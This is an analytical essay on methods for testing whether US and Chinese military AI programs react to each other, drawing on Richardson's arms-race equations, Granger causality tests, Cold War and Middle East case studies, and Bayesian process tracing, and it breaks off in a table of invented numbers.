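# Indicators for detecting action-reaction dynamics in US–China military AI

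## What would it mean for one side's military AI moves to cause the other's?

The US and Chinese militaries are both adopting artificial intelligence, for tasks ranging from office paperwork to flying drones beside fighter jets. Arms control specialists use the term "action-reaction" for a pattern in which one state makes a military move because its rival has made one. Many people believe that American and Chinese military AI programs drive each other in this way. Because this is a claim about causes, a list of what both countries are doing does not establish it.

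China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, uses the term "intelligentization" for modernization built on AI, the stage that follows mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (networks and sensors). The Pentagon has turned to frontier AI companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states with powerful AI might hold back and let rivals see it, cites recent awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. All four make large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarize, translate and reason. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense signed a memorandum ordering an "AI-first" force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, noticed that the memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, without arguing that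 one exists.

Some writers argue that American moves of this kind speed up China's. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes a loop in which the more the West treats AI as a winner-take-all contest, the more China feels compelled to accelerate, and Chinese progress then justifies further Western acceleration. Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly argued that the "Manhattan Project-like" program to build artificial general intelligence proposed to Congress could start the race it was presented as a response to.

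The usual reply is that China would do the same anyway. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which defends a contract for classified work, does not go quite that far, but it cites potential adversaries who are "increasingly integrating AI technologies into their systems". Hvylya's *Anthropic dispute sends a dangerous signal as China races to militarize AI* covers a *Foreign Affairs* article by researchers who want the Pentagon closer to the frontier labs for much the same reason. They say the PLA is already prototyping AI for autonomous vehicles, cyber operations and satellite targeting.

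This reply also contains an action-reaction claim. Anyone who says that the Pentagon must hire AI companies because the PLA is moving is saying that Chinese moves cause American ones. So the two camps disagree less about whether reaction happens than about who is reacting. They are also often talking about different things. Werner and Mateusz are mostly worried about superintelligence or something close to it, and evidence about that contest does little to show which side prompted the other to buy drone software.

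### A claim about what would have happened otherwise

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the classic statement of the idea in a September 1967 speech on nuclear weapons, saying that actions on either side "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later dismissed the notion as a "portentous tautology", and the word "necessarily" does leave it open to that criticism. If every purchase counts as a reaction to an earlier move by the rival, no record of purchases could disprove the claim.

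Under a counterfactual definition, a Chinese move is a reaction to an American move if, without the American move, the Chinese one would have come later, been smaller, taken another form or not happened at all. The same definition applies with the countries swapped. If the Chinese move would have come at the same time, at the same size and in the same form anyway, the claim that it was a reaction is false, however hostile the two governments are.

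The definition also allows both camps to be right. Suppose that without the American contracts, the PLA would still have bought language models, but two years later. Then the contracts sped China up, even though China would have bought the models anyway. The remaining questions are how large the effect was and whether a two-year difference matters.

In September 2025 China paraded drones that could fly autonomously alongside fighter jets. According to The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, US officials pushed American defense companies to step up, and in March 2026 the start-up Anduril began making similar-looking drones at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defense official called this part of an effort to close the gap with China. We can't observe what Anduril would have done without the parade, but its original schedule is a fair estimate. If the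 official is right, the parade led Anduril to start production three months earlier. It does not explain why the drone or the factory exists, though earlier Chinese moves might. The official's statement is weak evidence even for the three-month effect, since a company can start early simply because its factory is ready.

McNamara also counted "realistically potential actions" as triggers. This complicates any attempt to put moves in order, because a state that expects its rival to build something may build first, and then the reaction comes before the action. The cause in such a case is a belief about what the rival will do. Researchers therefore look for evidence of awareness, meaning that decision-makers knew of the rival's move, or expected it, and took it into account.

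A state can also treat a private company's product as a move by a rival government if it believes the two are linked. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities with those of the United States more broadly. The paper warns that adversaries may see close ties between AI companies and the US government even where the ties are weak. If so, a product launched without Pentagon funding could still prompt a Chinese military program.

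### Rivalry, parallel growth, imitation and reaction

Nobody seriously disputes that the United States and China are rivals, in that each measures itself against the other and plans for a possible war. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that China's leaders believe closer work between civilian and defense industries will let the PLA match and eventually surpass the US military. But a goal that stays the same for years cannot by itself explain why a unit bought a particular system in a particular month. Talk of rivalry also has domestic uses. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that declarations of an "arms race" are usually rhetoric used to press for more spending or to criticize whoever is in office.

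Parallel growth means only that both sides are doing more of something over the same period. Two countries' AI purchases can both rise for a decade even if neither country watches what the other is doing.

Imitation is harder to separate from reaction, since a state may copy a weapon because its rival has fielded one. Reaction depends on what prompted the decision to have the weapon, whatever the origin of its design. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defense. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both findings concern where the technology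 came from, and the American models would have been available to copy even if the Pentagon had signed no contracts.

### Domestic momentum and common cause

Two other explanations compete with reaction. The first is domestic momentum, meaning military growth driven by a state's own plans, agencies, firms and politics, whatever the rival does. Harold Brown, Defense Secretary under President Carter, gave an example when he complained that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed down. McNamara saw the same force in the United States. In the 1967 speech, he also spoke of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry: when a weapon works, pressure comes from many directions to buy more of it than is prudent.

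The obvious candidate for this role in Chinese military AI is military-civil fusion. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes it as a policy that Xi Jinping directs from the top to move commercial techniques, including language models, through procurement into military use. Once such a channel exists, it can keep delivering technology regardless of what the Pentagon does. The US may still have helped prompt the policy, since surpassing the US military is part of its rationale, even if routine now sustains its yearly output.

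It is easy to mistake the continuation of an existing program for a reaction to a rival. Werner lists a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, from May 2024, among China's retaliations for American export controls, but also mentions that it was the third such round in ten years. The first dates from 2014, eight years before Washington's broad chip controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot explain why China has such funds, though they may explain why the third was so large.

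The second alternative is a common cause, a third factor that leads both sides to act at once and can look like mutual reaction. The war in Ukraine is the standard example. Every military has seen there what cheap drones can do, and Washington and Beijing could each draw the lesson without reacting to the other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that wars outside the great-power rivalry serve as testing grounds for military AI and spread what works. They describe an existing network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge, which gives Beijing its own way to learn from the battlefield. A technical advance can also be a common cause. When language models became good enough to summarize reports and write code, both militaries gained the same reason to want them.

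More than one of these explanations can apply in a single case. Kempkey and colleagues think such wars are likely to accelerate military AI competition, so a common cause might start a build-up that the two sides then sustain by reacting to each other. Telling the three explanations apart requires tests based on the different evidence each would leave.

### Which way it runs and what form it takes

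Most of the policy argument concerns how American moves affect China, but the Ohio drones, if they were a reaction at all, were an American reaction to a Chinese display. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* suggested that the United States might double down on AI in response to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and the discovery that China was closer to parity than people had thought. This forecast needs the same testing as any claim about how Beijing reacts.

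A reaction may copy the rival's capability, counter it or only change the pace. The naval race before the First World War is a familiar example of copying. Britain's competitors built battleships to match or surpass its own, and Lewis Fry Richardson's equations later described this sort of mutual matching. A counter is a different capability from the one it responds to. Krepon finds action-reaction especially strong around 1970, when missile defenses and missiles with several warheads were maturing together. These technologies counter each other, because extra warheads can swamp a defense. In AI, the counter to a drone swarm might be a radio jammer, which a tally of AI contracts would miss. A change of pace is the hardest reaction to detect, since the state buys what it had already planned to buy, only sooner. The pace can also slow if a rival's restraint or failure makes a program seem less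 urgent.

### Why AI is harder to count than battleships

Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Lewis notes that earlier arms races had simple measures because anyone could count ships, missiles or bombs, though the count didn't show how well a navy could use them. He finds no agreed equivalent for AI, where there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can select figures to support any story. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, had already asked what the finish line would be. Machine learning includes methods for everything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies, and it is unclear what it would mean for a country to be "better" at all of them. Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI, also rejects the term "arms race" and told Rodriguez in an interview that he prefers "adoption competition".

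Military AI is hard to observe partly because it is software. A drone looks the same in a satellite photograph before and after an update that lets it pick its own targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites partnerships between defense contractors and leading AI companies and predicts that frontier models will augment tools that militaries already have. Much military AI will therefore be added to equipment that analysts already count in other categories.

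AI is also dual-use: the same product can serve civilians and soldiers. In October 2024 the Chinese military issued a notice seeking GLM language models, made by the Beijing company Zhipu, to run on an office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). That could be an arms purchase or office software, depending on what the office does.

Militaries buy AI in small pieces. CSET collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which won more than one. No single contract is a distinct move in the way that building a battleship is, so an analyst has to decide which small purchases belong together before asking what caused them.

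Much of the public evidence comes from procurement documents. A procurement request, also called a tender or request for proposal, is a public notice in which a military unit says what it wants to buy. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), CSET examined thousands of them. An award notice comes later and names the winning supplier, sometimes with the price. A request shows what a unit wanted, but doesn't establish that the unit bought or used it. One PLA notice from July 2026, for instance, specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for it to support "intelligent attack", but the congressional investigators who cited it identified no live operation in which the military had used the model. Secrecy also limits the public record on both sides. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum, for example, had a classified annex.

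Five kinds of public indicator bear on whether either country is reacting to the other:

- Chinese military procurement notices, both requests and awards. They carry dates and describe what the buyer wanted, so an analyst can set them beside American contracts and the releases of new models.
- Military budgets, which could show whether one side's spending shifts after the other's does.
- Launch dates of programs, which give an order of events and, where an earlier schedule survives, some idea of what would have happened otherwise.
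- Doctrinal and technical writings, including journal papers and patents, which can reveal what officers and engineers knew about the rival's work and what they took from it.
- Official statements, in which governments give their own reasons for what they do, often to an audience that they want to persuade.

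## How were earlier arms races tested for reaction?

Since the First World War, researchers have used budgets and weapon counts to test whether one state's arming causes another's. Most have started from a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who mainly studied the weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, according to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020). The equations show clearly what a reaction would look like in numbers, but finding one in real data has been much harder.

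### Richardson's equations

Call the two countries A and B, and their levels of arms x and y. Richardson's model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term ky is A's reaction to B. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's growth because its existing arsenal costs money to keep. The constant g is grievance, which makes A arm even if B has nothing. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B. A reacts to B if k is above zero, and B reacts to A if l is above zero, but either can be true without the other.

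If k = l = 0.2, a = b = 0.3 and g = h = 10, each side's arsenal settles at 100, where its rate of change is zero (0.2 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 0). If neither side reacts (k = l = 0), each settles at about 33 (10 divided by 0.3). So in the first case, two-thirds of each arsenal exists only because of the other side's. If only A reacts, A settles at about 56 and B at about 33.

The two sides settle only if ab > kl, that is, if fatigue outweighs reaction. In the example, ab is 0.09 and kl is 0.04. One extra unit of arms in B eventually leads A to hold two-thirds of a unit more (k divided by a), which leads B to add two-thirds of that, and so on in shrinking steps. If k and l were 0.4, each step would be larger than the one before, and both arsenals would grow without limit. Even in the stable case, adjustment is slow. If time is measured in years, two countries that had ignored each other at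 33 and then began to react would take about seven years to get halfway from 33 to 100.

Some states have followed rules like this. Before 1914, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, which committed it in advance to matching their growth. But Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he left much of their meaning open. Smith notes that *a* could stand for fatigue, bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a state moves towards the level of arms it wants, so the same estimate would support three different interpretations.

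### How a shared cause passes for reaction

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending on both sides grew exponentially, as it does in the unstable version of the model, and he counted this as support. But spending can also grow exponentially in two countries that have busy arms industries and ignore each other, or in two countries that are both responding to a third. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different causes would produce the same data.

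An invented example shows how bad the problem can get. Suppose A and B ignore each other, but both buy drones because a war elsewhere keeps showing how useful they are. B adjusts its budget to news from the war immediately, while A's slower budget process delays its adjustment by a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's drone budget | 10 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
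| A's drone budget | 9 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

Fitting Richardson's first equation to A's yearly budget changes gives k = 1, a = 1 and g = 0, which match the data perfectly. In year 5, for instance, A's budget rises by 4, which is B's year-4 budget of 17 minus A's of 13. An analyst would wrongly conclude that A reacts strongly to B. The true value of k is zero, so A would have bought just as many drones if B had canceled its own.

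Controlling for the war would not show whether A's budget responds to B's, because B's budget and the war's lessons are perfectly correlated. The analyst would need a year in which B's budget changed for a reason unrelated to the war, and could then check whether A's budget followed.

### Granger causality

In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on forecasting. In an arms race, it checks whether country B's past budgets improve a forecast of country A's next budget that already uses A's own past budgets. If they do, B's spending is said to "Granger-cause" A's. Mortensen (2014), in *Granger kausalitet*, a Danish introduction to the method, describes the usual procedure. The researcher fits one regression on A's past budgets and a second that adds B's, then uses an F-test to check whether the second has smaller errors by more than chance would explain. Repeating the test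 with the countries swapped shows whether prediction works in one direction, both or neither.

The test improves on Richardson's because it uses A's own past spending to account for steady growth at home, but it does not establish causation. A falling barometer, for example, helps predict rain without causing it. In the invented drone series, B's past budgets predict A's perfectly, so if the pattern continued for long enough, B would count as a Granger cause of A. The test can also get the direction backwards if A arms in anticipation of B, because A's spending will then predict B's.

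Budgets create a further difficulty that Mortensen calls "pseudo lags". Governments usually decide in one year what they will spend in the next. B's spending in 1960 may predict A's in 1961 even though A set its 1961 budget during 1960, while B was still spending. The apparent response a year later may be two decisions made at about the same time.

The answer can also depend on how many past years, or lags, the researcher includes. In Mortensen's example, which uses American figures for 1950–2009, military spending appears to drive the size of the economy when one lag is included (p = 0.03), but not the reverse (p = 0.50). With three lags, the conclusion reverses. Statistical rules exist for choosing the number of lags, but they do not always give the same number.

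### What the Cold War studies found

Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, applied causality tests to twelve pairs of military spending series commonly described as arms races. In most pairs, the two series were independent. In the rest, the series were interdependent, but not in the form Richardson proposed. Independence in such a test does not prove that neither side reacted, since a reaction could have been too quick, too slow or too small to show up in yearly totals. Still, the results mean that the common description of two countries as being in an arms race is poor evidence that they were in one.

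Two years later, the political scientist John Freeman reanalyzed an earlier Granger study of arms races in *Granger Causality and the Time Series Analysis of Political Relationships*. He used US and Soviet defense spending for 1949–1975. Past American spending improved the forecast of Soviet spending (F = 4.24, significant at the 1 percent level), but past Soviet spending did not improve the forecast of American spending (F = 1.40). Mortensen takes this to mean that the Americans drove the race.

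Freeman's result rests on little data. He had 27 annual figures, and his test used four years of the rival's past spending, which left at most 23 usable years. More importantly, the F-test does not show whether Soviet spending rose after American increases or after American cuts, because either pattern would improve the forecast. The second pattern is plausible. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, point out that US defense spending fell by 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while the Soviet Union was greatly expanding its nuclear forces. They also quote Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute, who wrote in 1969 that if Soviet outlays on strategic forces were a reaction to American outlays at all, they were a reaction to the decline in American outlays.

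Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, Trachtenberg and his co-authors dispute the argument that American weapons programs provoke other countries' programs. Many of their witnesses are former officials who worked on nuclear policy and probably feel some loyalty to the programs. The historical studies they cite are harder to dismiss. One, done for the Pentagon in 1995, concluded that the Soviets did respond to American advances in the quality of weapons, but that the number of Soviet weapons was due mostly to a defense industry that needed steady production. So a state can choose what to build in reaction to a rival while domestic momentum drives how much it builds, and a test on total spending would mostly detect the domestic momentum.

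In *Armaments and Arms Control* (1975), Graham Allison and Frederic Morris attributed American weapons choices largely to the interests and routines of the military services and other government agencies that develop and buy them. Studies of this kind help explain why a weapon took the form it did, but they are less useful for ruling out a reaction to a rival, because a service that wants a new missile for its own reasons may get the money only when the rival builds one.

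Albert Wohlstetter attacked a different part of the theory. In its usual version, American planners assume the worst about Soviet plans, build too much, and so push Moscow to build more. In two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter compared US forecasts of Soviet missile deployments with what the Soviets actually deployed, and found that the forecasts tended to be too low. This counts against the claim that exaggerated fears drove the American build-up. It does not refute action-reaction in general, since a government that underestimates its rival can still react to the deployments it expects.

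Americans also sometimes overestimated the Soviet build-up. By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had caught up and was adding about 500 a year, which would have given it roughly 7,000 after a decade. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections were as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The article argues that the Soviet program created a sense of vulnerability in the United States, and that this feeling was largely responsible for the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s. If so, the United States was reacting to the Soviet Union. Freeman's test found no reaction in that direction, but his data end in 1975, just before this build-up began.

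Some of the reactions that historians suspect would not look like reactions in Richardson's model. Trachtenberg and colleagues suggest that better American air defenses in the 1950s and early 1960s may have led the Soviets to put less emphasis on bombers, and that the American decision not to build a full missile defense in the early 1970s may have encouraged Moscow to pursue missiles that could destroy hardened targets. Richardson's k is always positive, so it does not allow for a buildup that leads the other side to cut back, or for a decision not to build that leads the other side to build. Both Soviet responses could still be reactions in the counterfactual sense.

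### Two rivalries where reaction did appear

Defenders of the action-reaction idea argue, with good reason, that the null results rely on the wrong measure, annual budgets. The Middle East is their best example. Rattinger (1976), in *From War to War to War*, studied Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria between the wars of 1956, 1967 and 1973. He argued that military spending meant little there, because so many weapons arrived as aid, as gifts or in exchange for political allegiance. So he counted tanks, combat aircraft and ships year by year. He also scored their capability by multiplying speed, payload and combat radius, and for the second period he added troop numbers.

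Rattinger found reaction on both sides between 1956 and 1967. For example, each extra Egyptian combat aircraft was associated with about 0.4 more Israeli ones a year later. Between 1967 and 1973, almost all the reaction was Israeli, apart from a two-way race in missile boats with Syria. His earlier study of the same countries' budgets had found interaction in the first period but nothing significant in the second, so the weapon counts showed an Israeli reaction that was not detected in the budget data.

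The study's weakness is its small amount of data. One reported link, between the manpower of the Iraqi and Israeli armies, rests on four observations. The equation fits them almost perfectly, but so would nearly any equation with three adjustable numbers. Rattinger also fitted 1,080 equations, and a 5 percent significance threshold will pass about one in twenty even where no relationship exists. He replied that he never fitted more than three near-identical equations to the same subset of the data. That limits chance results within each subset, but he tested many subsets.

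Many reactions that had looked significant disappeared once Rattinger corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of prediction errors to persist from one year to the next. If Israel had more tanks than the equation predicted in one year, for example, it tended to have more than predicted the next year too, so the two years were not independent evidence. Autocorrelation was high enough to need correcting in more than three-quarters of the regressions.

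India and Pakistan are the other well-known case, and tests on their military budgets did find a reaction. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) reviewed evidence of a fairly stable Richardson-type process in the two countries' military spending, in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. The data covered 35 years and two neighbors that had fought wars and were focused on each other, but the apparent breakdown makes the relationship a poor basis for extrapolation.

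Results elsewhere are mixed. *Arms races in the developing world* (2002) applied causality tests to the military spending of potential adversaries and found that some pairs appeared to be in arms races while others set their spending independently. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. He also warns that the model is so unspecific that researchers can keep changing the measure, the lags and the years until the result confirms what they already believed.

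### What the data would have to look like

A statistical test for reaction first needs a long series of observations. Rattinger pointed out in *Econometrics and Arms Races* (1976) that with six observations and four explanatory variables, a model has to explain more than 99 percent of the variation before the result is significant. Language models became widely usable only in late 2022, so a yearly count of either military's purchases of them would have about four points by the end of 2026. Monthly counts would give more points but cover the same four years, which may be too short if reactions take years to unfold. More precise dates do help establish the order of events. Granger warned that when observations are too far apart, a one-way effect can look like mutual feedback, so dated procurement notices have an advantage over annual budgets.

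The units also have to be comparable. The exchange rate used to convert two countries' budgets into one currency can change the result. States also differ in how much capability they get for the same spending. A large part of the US defense budget pays the people in an all-volunteer force, and official Chinese figures may not cover everything China spends. Rattinger counted weapons to avoid some of these problems, but a count of AI contracts would give an office chatbot the same weight as the software for a drone swarm.

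The classical model assumes that each side reacts instantly, but procurement takes time, so later versions add a delay. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) is a recent example. The length of the delay has to be based on knowledge of how the state buys weapons. Rattinger found that Syria's air force took three years to respond to Israel's, and plausibly attributed this to Syria's shifting relations with Moscow and its trouble getting aircraft. A researcher who picks whichever lag fits best, without such a reason, is likely to find a reaction at some lag. For military AI, the right lag could be a few months for a commercial model that a unit can license, or several years for a new autonomous aircraft.

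Each side's beliefs about the other are the hardest thing to measure. States react to the rival's program as they perceive it. If Washington built in the late 1970s against a Soviet force that existed mainly in its own projections, a regression on the true Soviet numbers would use the wrong variable. Wohlstetter's comparison was valuable partly because it used dated forecasts, which recorded beliefs before anyone knew the outcome. For military AI, neither government has a comparable public series of forecasts of the other's purchases, so researchers have to use process tracing to reconstruct those beliefs from documents about particular decisions.

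## What evidence would separate reaction from other causes?

In process tracing, the researcher takes a single decision, such as a PLA order for radio jammers, works out what evidence each possible cause would have left behind, and looks for it. *Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett 2014) describes the method as the systematic study of evidence from within one case to assess rival explanations of that case. It requires a clear idea of what a reaction would look like, but not decades of budget data.

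### Magnitude, timing, awareness and specificity

In *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics*, Buzan and Herring (1998) describe action-reaction using three variables: magnitude, timing and awareness.

Magnitude is the size of the response relative to the move. Suppose the PLA's spending on language models had been growing by 20 percent a year, and grew by 20 percent again in the year after the Pentagon signed its contracts with AI companies. Then there is little extra growth to attribute to the contracts. If spending doubled instead, the increase needs an explanation, though the contracts may not be the cause. Spending is only a rough measure of a response, because a small purchase can fully counter a large one. A jammer, for example, may cost far less than the drone swarm it disables.

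Both the order of events and the delay between them can help rule out a reaction. A response can't come before the buyer knew of the rival's move or expected it, and there must be enough time to produce the response. A unit could plausibly license a language model within weeks of reading about an American contract. Designing an autonomous aircraft takes much longer, so if a Chinese prototype flew a month after an American one, something earlier must have prompted it.

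Timing is most useful when rival explanations predict different dates. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, gives the example of Moscow's decision not to use force in 1989. Scholars have explained it by the changing balance of material power, changes in the Soviet ruling coalition, and lessons Soviet leaders drew from their failure in Afghanistan. Bennett favored the Afghanistan explanation because Soviet policy shifted around the time the leaders would have absorbed those lessons.

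It is easy to show that someone in a military knew about a rival's program, but much harder to show that the person who approved a purchase took it into account. Chinese officers and engineers publish articles about foreign weapons, so someone in the PLA almost always knew about any well-known American program. Similarly, an American general who watched the September 2025 parade in Beijing knew about the drones, but that doesn't show that they influenced what the US bought.

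A fourth useful variable is specificity, or whether the response matches or counters the particular move. For example, if the United States fields a drone swarm that communicates on an unusual radio band and the PLA then orders a jammer for that band, the order is a specific response to the swarm in a way that an order for general command software would not be.

Wang argues that such details matter because different causes can produce the same general outcome, but the details usually differ. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of causation as a pattern in which changing the details of a cause changes the details of its effect. If someone throws a rock at a bottle a second later, the bottle shatters a second later. Likewise, if the swarm caused the PLA's order, the PLA would have ordered a different jammer had the swarm used another frequency band.

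Specificity also helps with an objection that Wang takes from the philosopher Rosa Runhardt. A researcher can document every step in a chain of events without showing that any step caused the next. Runhardt's example is a study of the Second Chechen War. The study established that foreign fighters arrived, followed by schools and training camps and then suicide bombings, but not that the bombings depended on the camps. An analyst could similarly find a Pentagon contract, a PLA institute's report on it and a PLA purchase a few months later, and still not know whether the purchase depended on the report. The link would be much more believable if the purchase reproduced an odd requirement found only in the American contract.

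A system that counters a rival's is usually better evidence of reaction than one that resembles it. Two countries' drones may look alike because the same shape flies well, or because one country copied the other's design for a drone it already meant to build. There are fewer other explanations for a device that works only against the rival's system.

### What each explanation predicts

The strength of evidence for reaction depends on which other explanation it is compared with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise against testing a hypothesis against its negation (here, "not reaction"), because a hypothesis can be false in endlessly many ways. They imagine a murder scene where the police find suspect A's glove. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker if the other suspect is A's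 bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it.

In military AI, the alternative explanations to reaction are domestic momentum, two kinds of common cause (a technical advance and a third party's war), and imitation without threat. In the last case, a state copies something because it looks useful and would have copied it from an ally just as readily. Such imitation can closely resemble reaction. If only the rival had the idea, the copy depends on the rival's move and so counts as a reaction in form. But fear did not motivate it, because the state would have copied a friendlier rival too.

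In the table, "expected" means the trace should usually appear if the explanation is true, "possible" means it might appear, and "unlikely" means it would be surprising to find it. An asterisk marks a trace that all five explanations allow, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

| Trace | Reaction | Domestic momentum | Technical advance | Third party's war | Imitation without threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
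| Both sides buy more in the same years* | Expected | Possible | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The purchase comes soon after the rival's move* | Expected | Possible | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Officers write about the rival's system* | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| The system resembles the rival's* | Possible | Possible | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The purchase follows a plan that predates any sign of the rival's move | Unlikely | Expected | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
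| Militaries outside the rivalry buy the same thing at the same time | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| The requirements address failures seen in the third party's war | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected | Unlikely |
| The system counters a feature peculiar to the rival's | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| An internal order changes an earlier plan and cites the rival's move as the reason | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

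Unfortunately, the traces marked with asterisks are the easiest to find. A news archive is enough to show that both countries are buying more AI and that their officers read about each other.

Looking at militaries outside the rivalry is a fairly easy check. If the French and Brazilian armed forces began buying small drones with onboard target recognition in the same year as the American and Chinese ones, a common cause becomes more likely. Runhardt recommends this kind of comparison with similar cases where the supposed cause is absent. Wang objects that such cases are hard to find, which is a reasonable objection here because no other pair of countries has comparable AI industries and comparable reasons to plan for war with each other. The comparison can still show that a purchase doesn't require a US–China rivalry.

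The five explanations can also be true together. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but in 2019 he added a note accepting that they need not be. Fairfield and Charman handle this by dividing a mixture into mutually exclusive grades. For a Chinese drone program, the grades might run from "almost entirely domestic momentum" through "both in roughly equal measure" to "almost entirely reaction". They need careful definitions, because two analysts can mean different things by "roughly equal".

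### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted clues by how certain they are to appear if an explanation is true, and by whether anything else would produce them too. *Process Tracing* (Bennett and Checkel, 2012) sets out the four resulting tests, mostly using Van Evera's examples from crime.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence could be missing even if an explanation is true, and could be present if a different explanation is true. Anduril's early start on drone production in Ohio is an example, because the company could have been reacting to the Beijing parade or the factory could simply have been ready. Finding such evidence only slightly weakens the rival explanations.

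A hoop test checks for a condition that an explanation can hardly do without. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. For reaction, the buyer must have made the decision after learning of the rival's move or having reason to expect it. The Chinese military's notice seeking Zhipu's language models dates from October 2024, fifteen months before the Pentagon's "AI-first" memorandum, so the memorandum did not prompt the notice unless somebody in Beijing foresaw it. The July 2026 notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range passes the test, but so does every other Chinese notice issued after January 2026, so passing is weak evidence of reaction. Bennett and Checkel make the same point about the murder example, where the accused's presence in the state is very weak evidence of guilt if he never leaves it.

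A smoking gun is evidence that a reaction often doesn't leave behind but that other causes would rarely produce. An example would be an internal PLA order to bring a drone program forward because of a named American aircraft. Such an order would be strong evidence of a reaction, but its absence would not rule one out, since most such orders never become public. Bennett and Checkel note, however, that a smoking gun in a suspect's hand means less if the murder took place at a shooting range. Similarly, talk of foreign threats can be common in defense ministries. If American officials cite China whenever they ask for money, a Pentagon memo that cites China is weak evidence of why the program exists.

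A doubly decisive test looks for evidence that would certainly exist if the explanation were true and would not exist otherwise. Van Evera's example is a bank camera that films the face of every robber. In military AI, the nearest equivalent would be a complete planning file for an American drone program, with the schedule from the week before the Beijing parade, the revised schedule, and the minutes of the meeting that changed it. The file would show whether planners changed the schedule because of the parade. Governments tend to keep such files closed for decades.

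These categories are approximate. Bennett wrote that passing a hoop test was "necessary" for an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test "sufficient". He later withdrew both words as too strong, because evidence can be wrong and someone may later think of a better explanation. Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names. They argue that clues differ only in degree, and that a researcher should ask how probable each clue is under each explanation.

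### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, turns those probabilities into a conclusion:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × (probability of the clue under reaction ÷ probability of the clue under the rival explanation)

Suppose a Chinese purchase was either a reaction to an American program or the result of a common cause, and an analyst initially considers the two explanations equally likely. The purchase came soon after the American program, and the analyst judges that this timing had a probability of 0.8 if the purchase was a reaction and 0.6 if there was a common cause. The timing is therefore about 1.33 times as likely if the purchase was a reaction, which raises the probability of that explanation from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

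Now suppose the analyst has an internal directive naming the American program as the reason for the purchase. The analyst might find such a document with probability 0.2 if the purchase was a reaction to the program, and 0.01 if the two had a common cause. The likelihood ratio is 20, which raises the analyst's belief in reaction from 50 percent to about 95 percent.

| Clue (invented numbers) | Probability under reaction | Probability under common cause | Belief in reaction if found | Belief in reaction if missing |
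|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase soon after the rival's move | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
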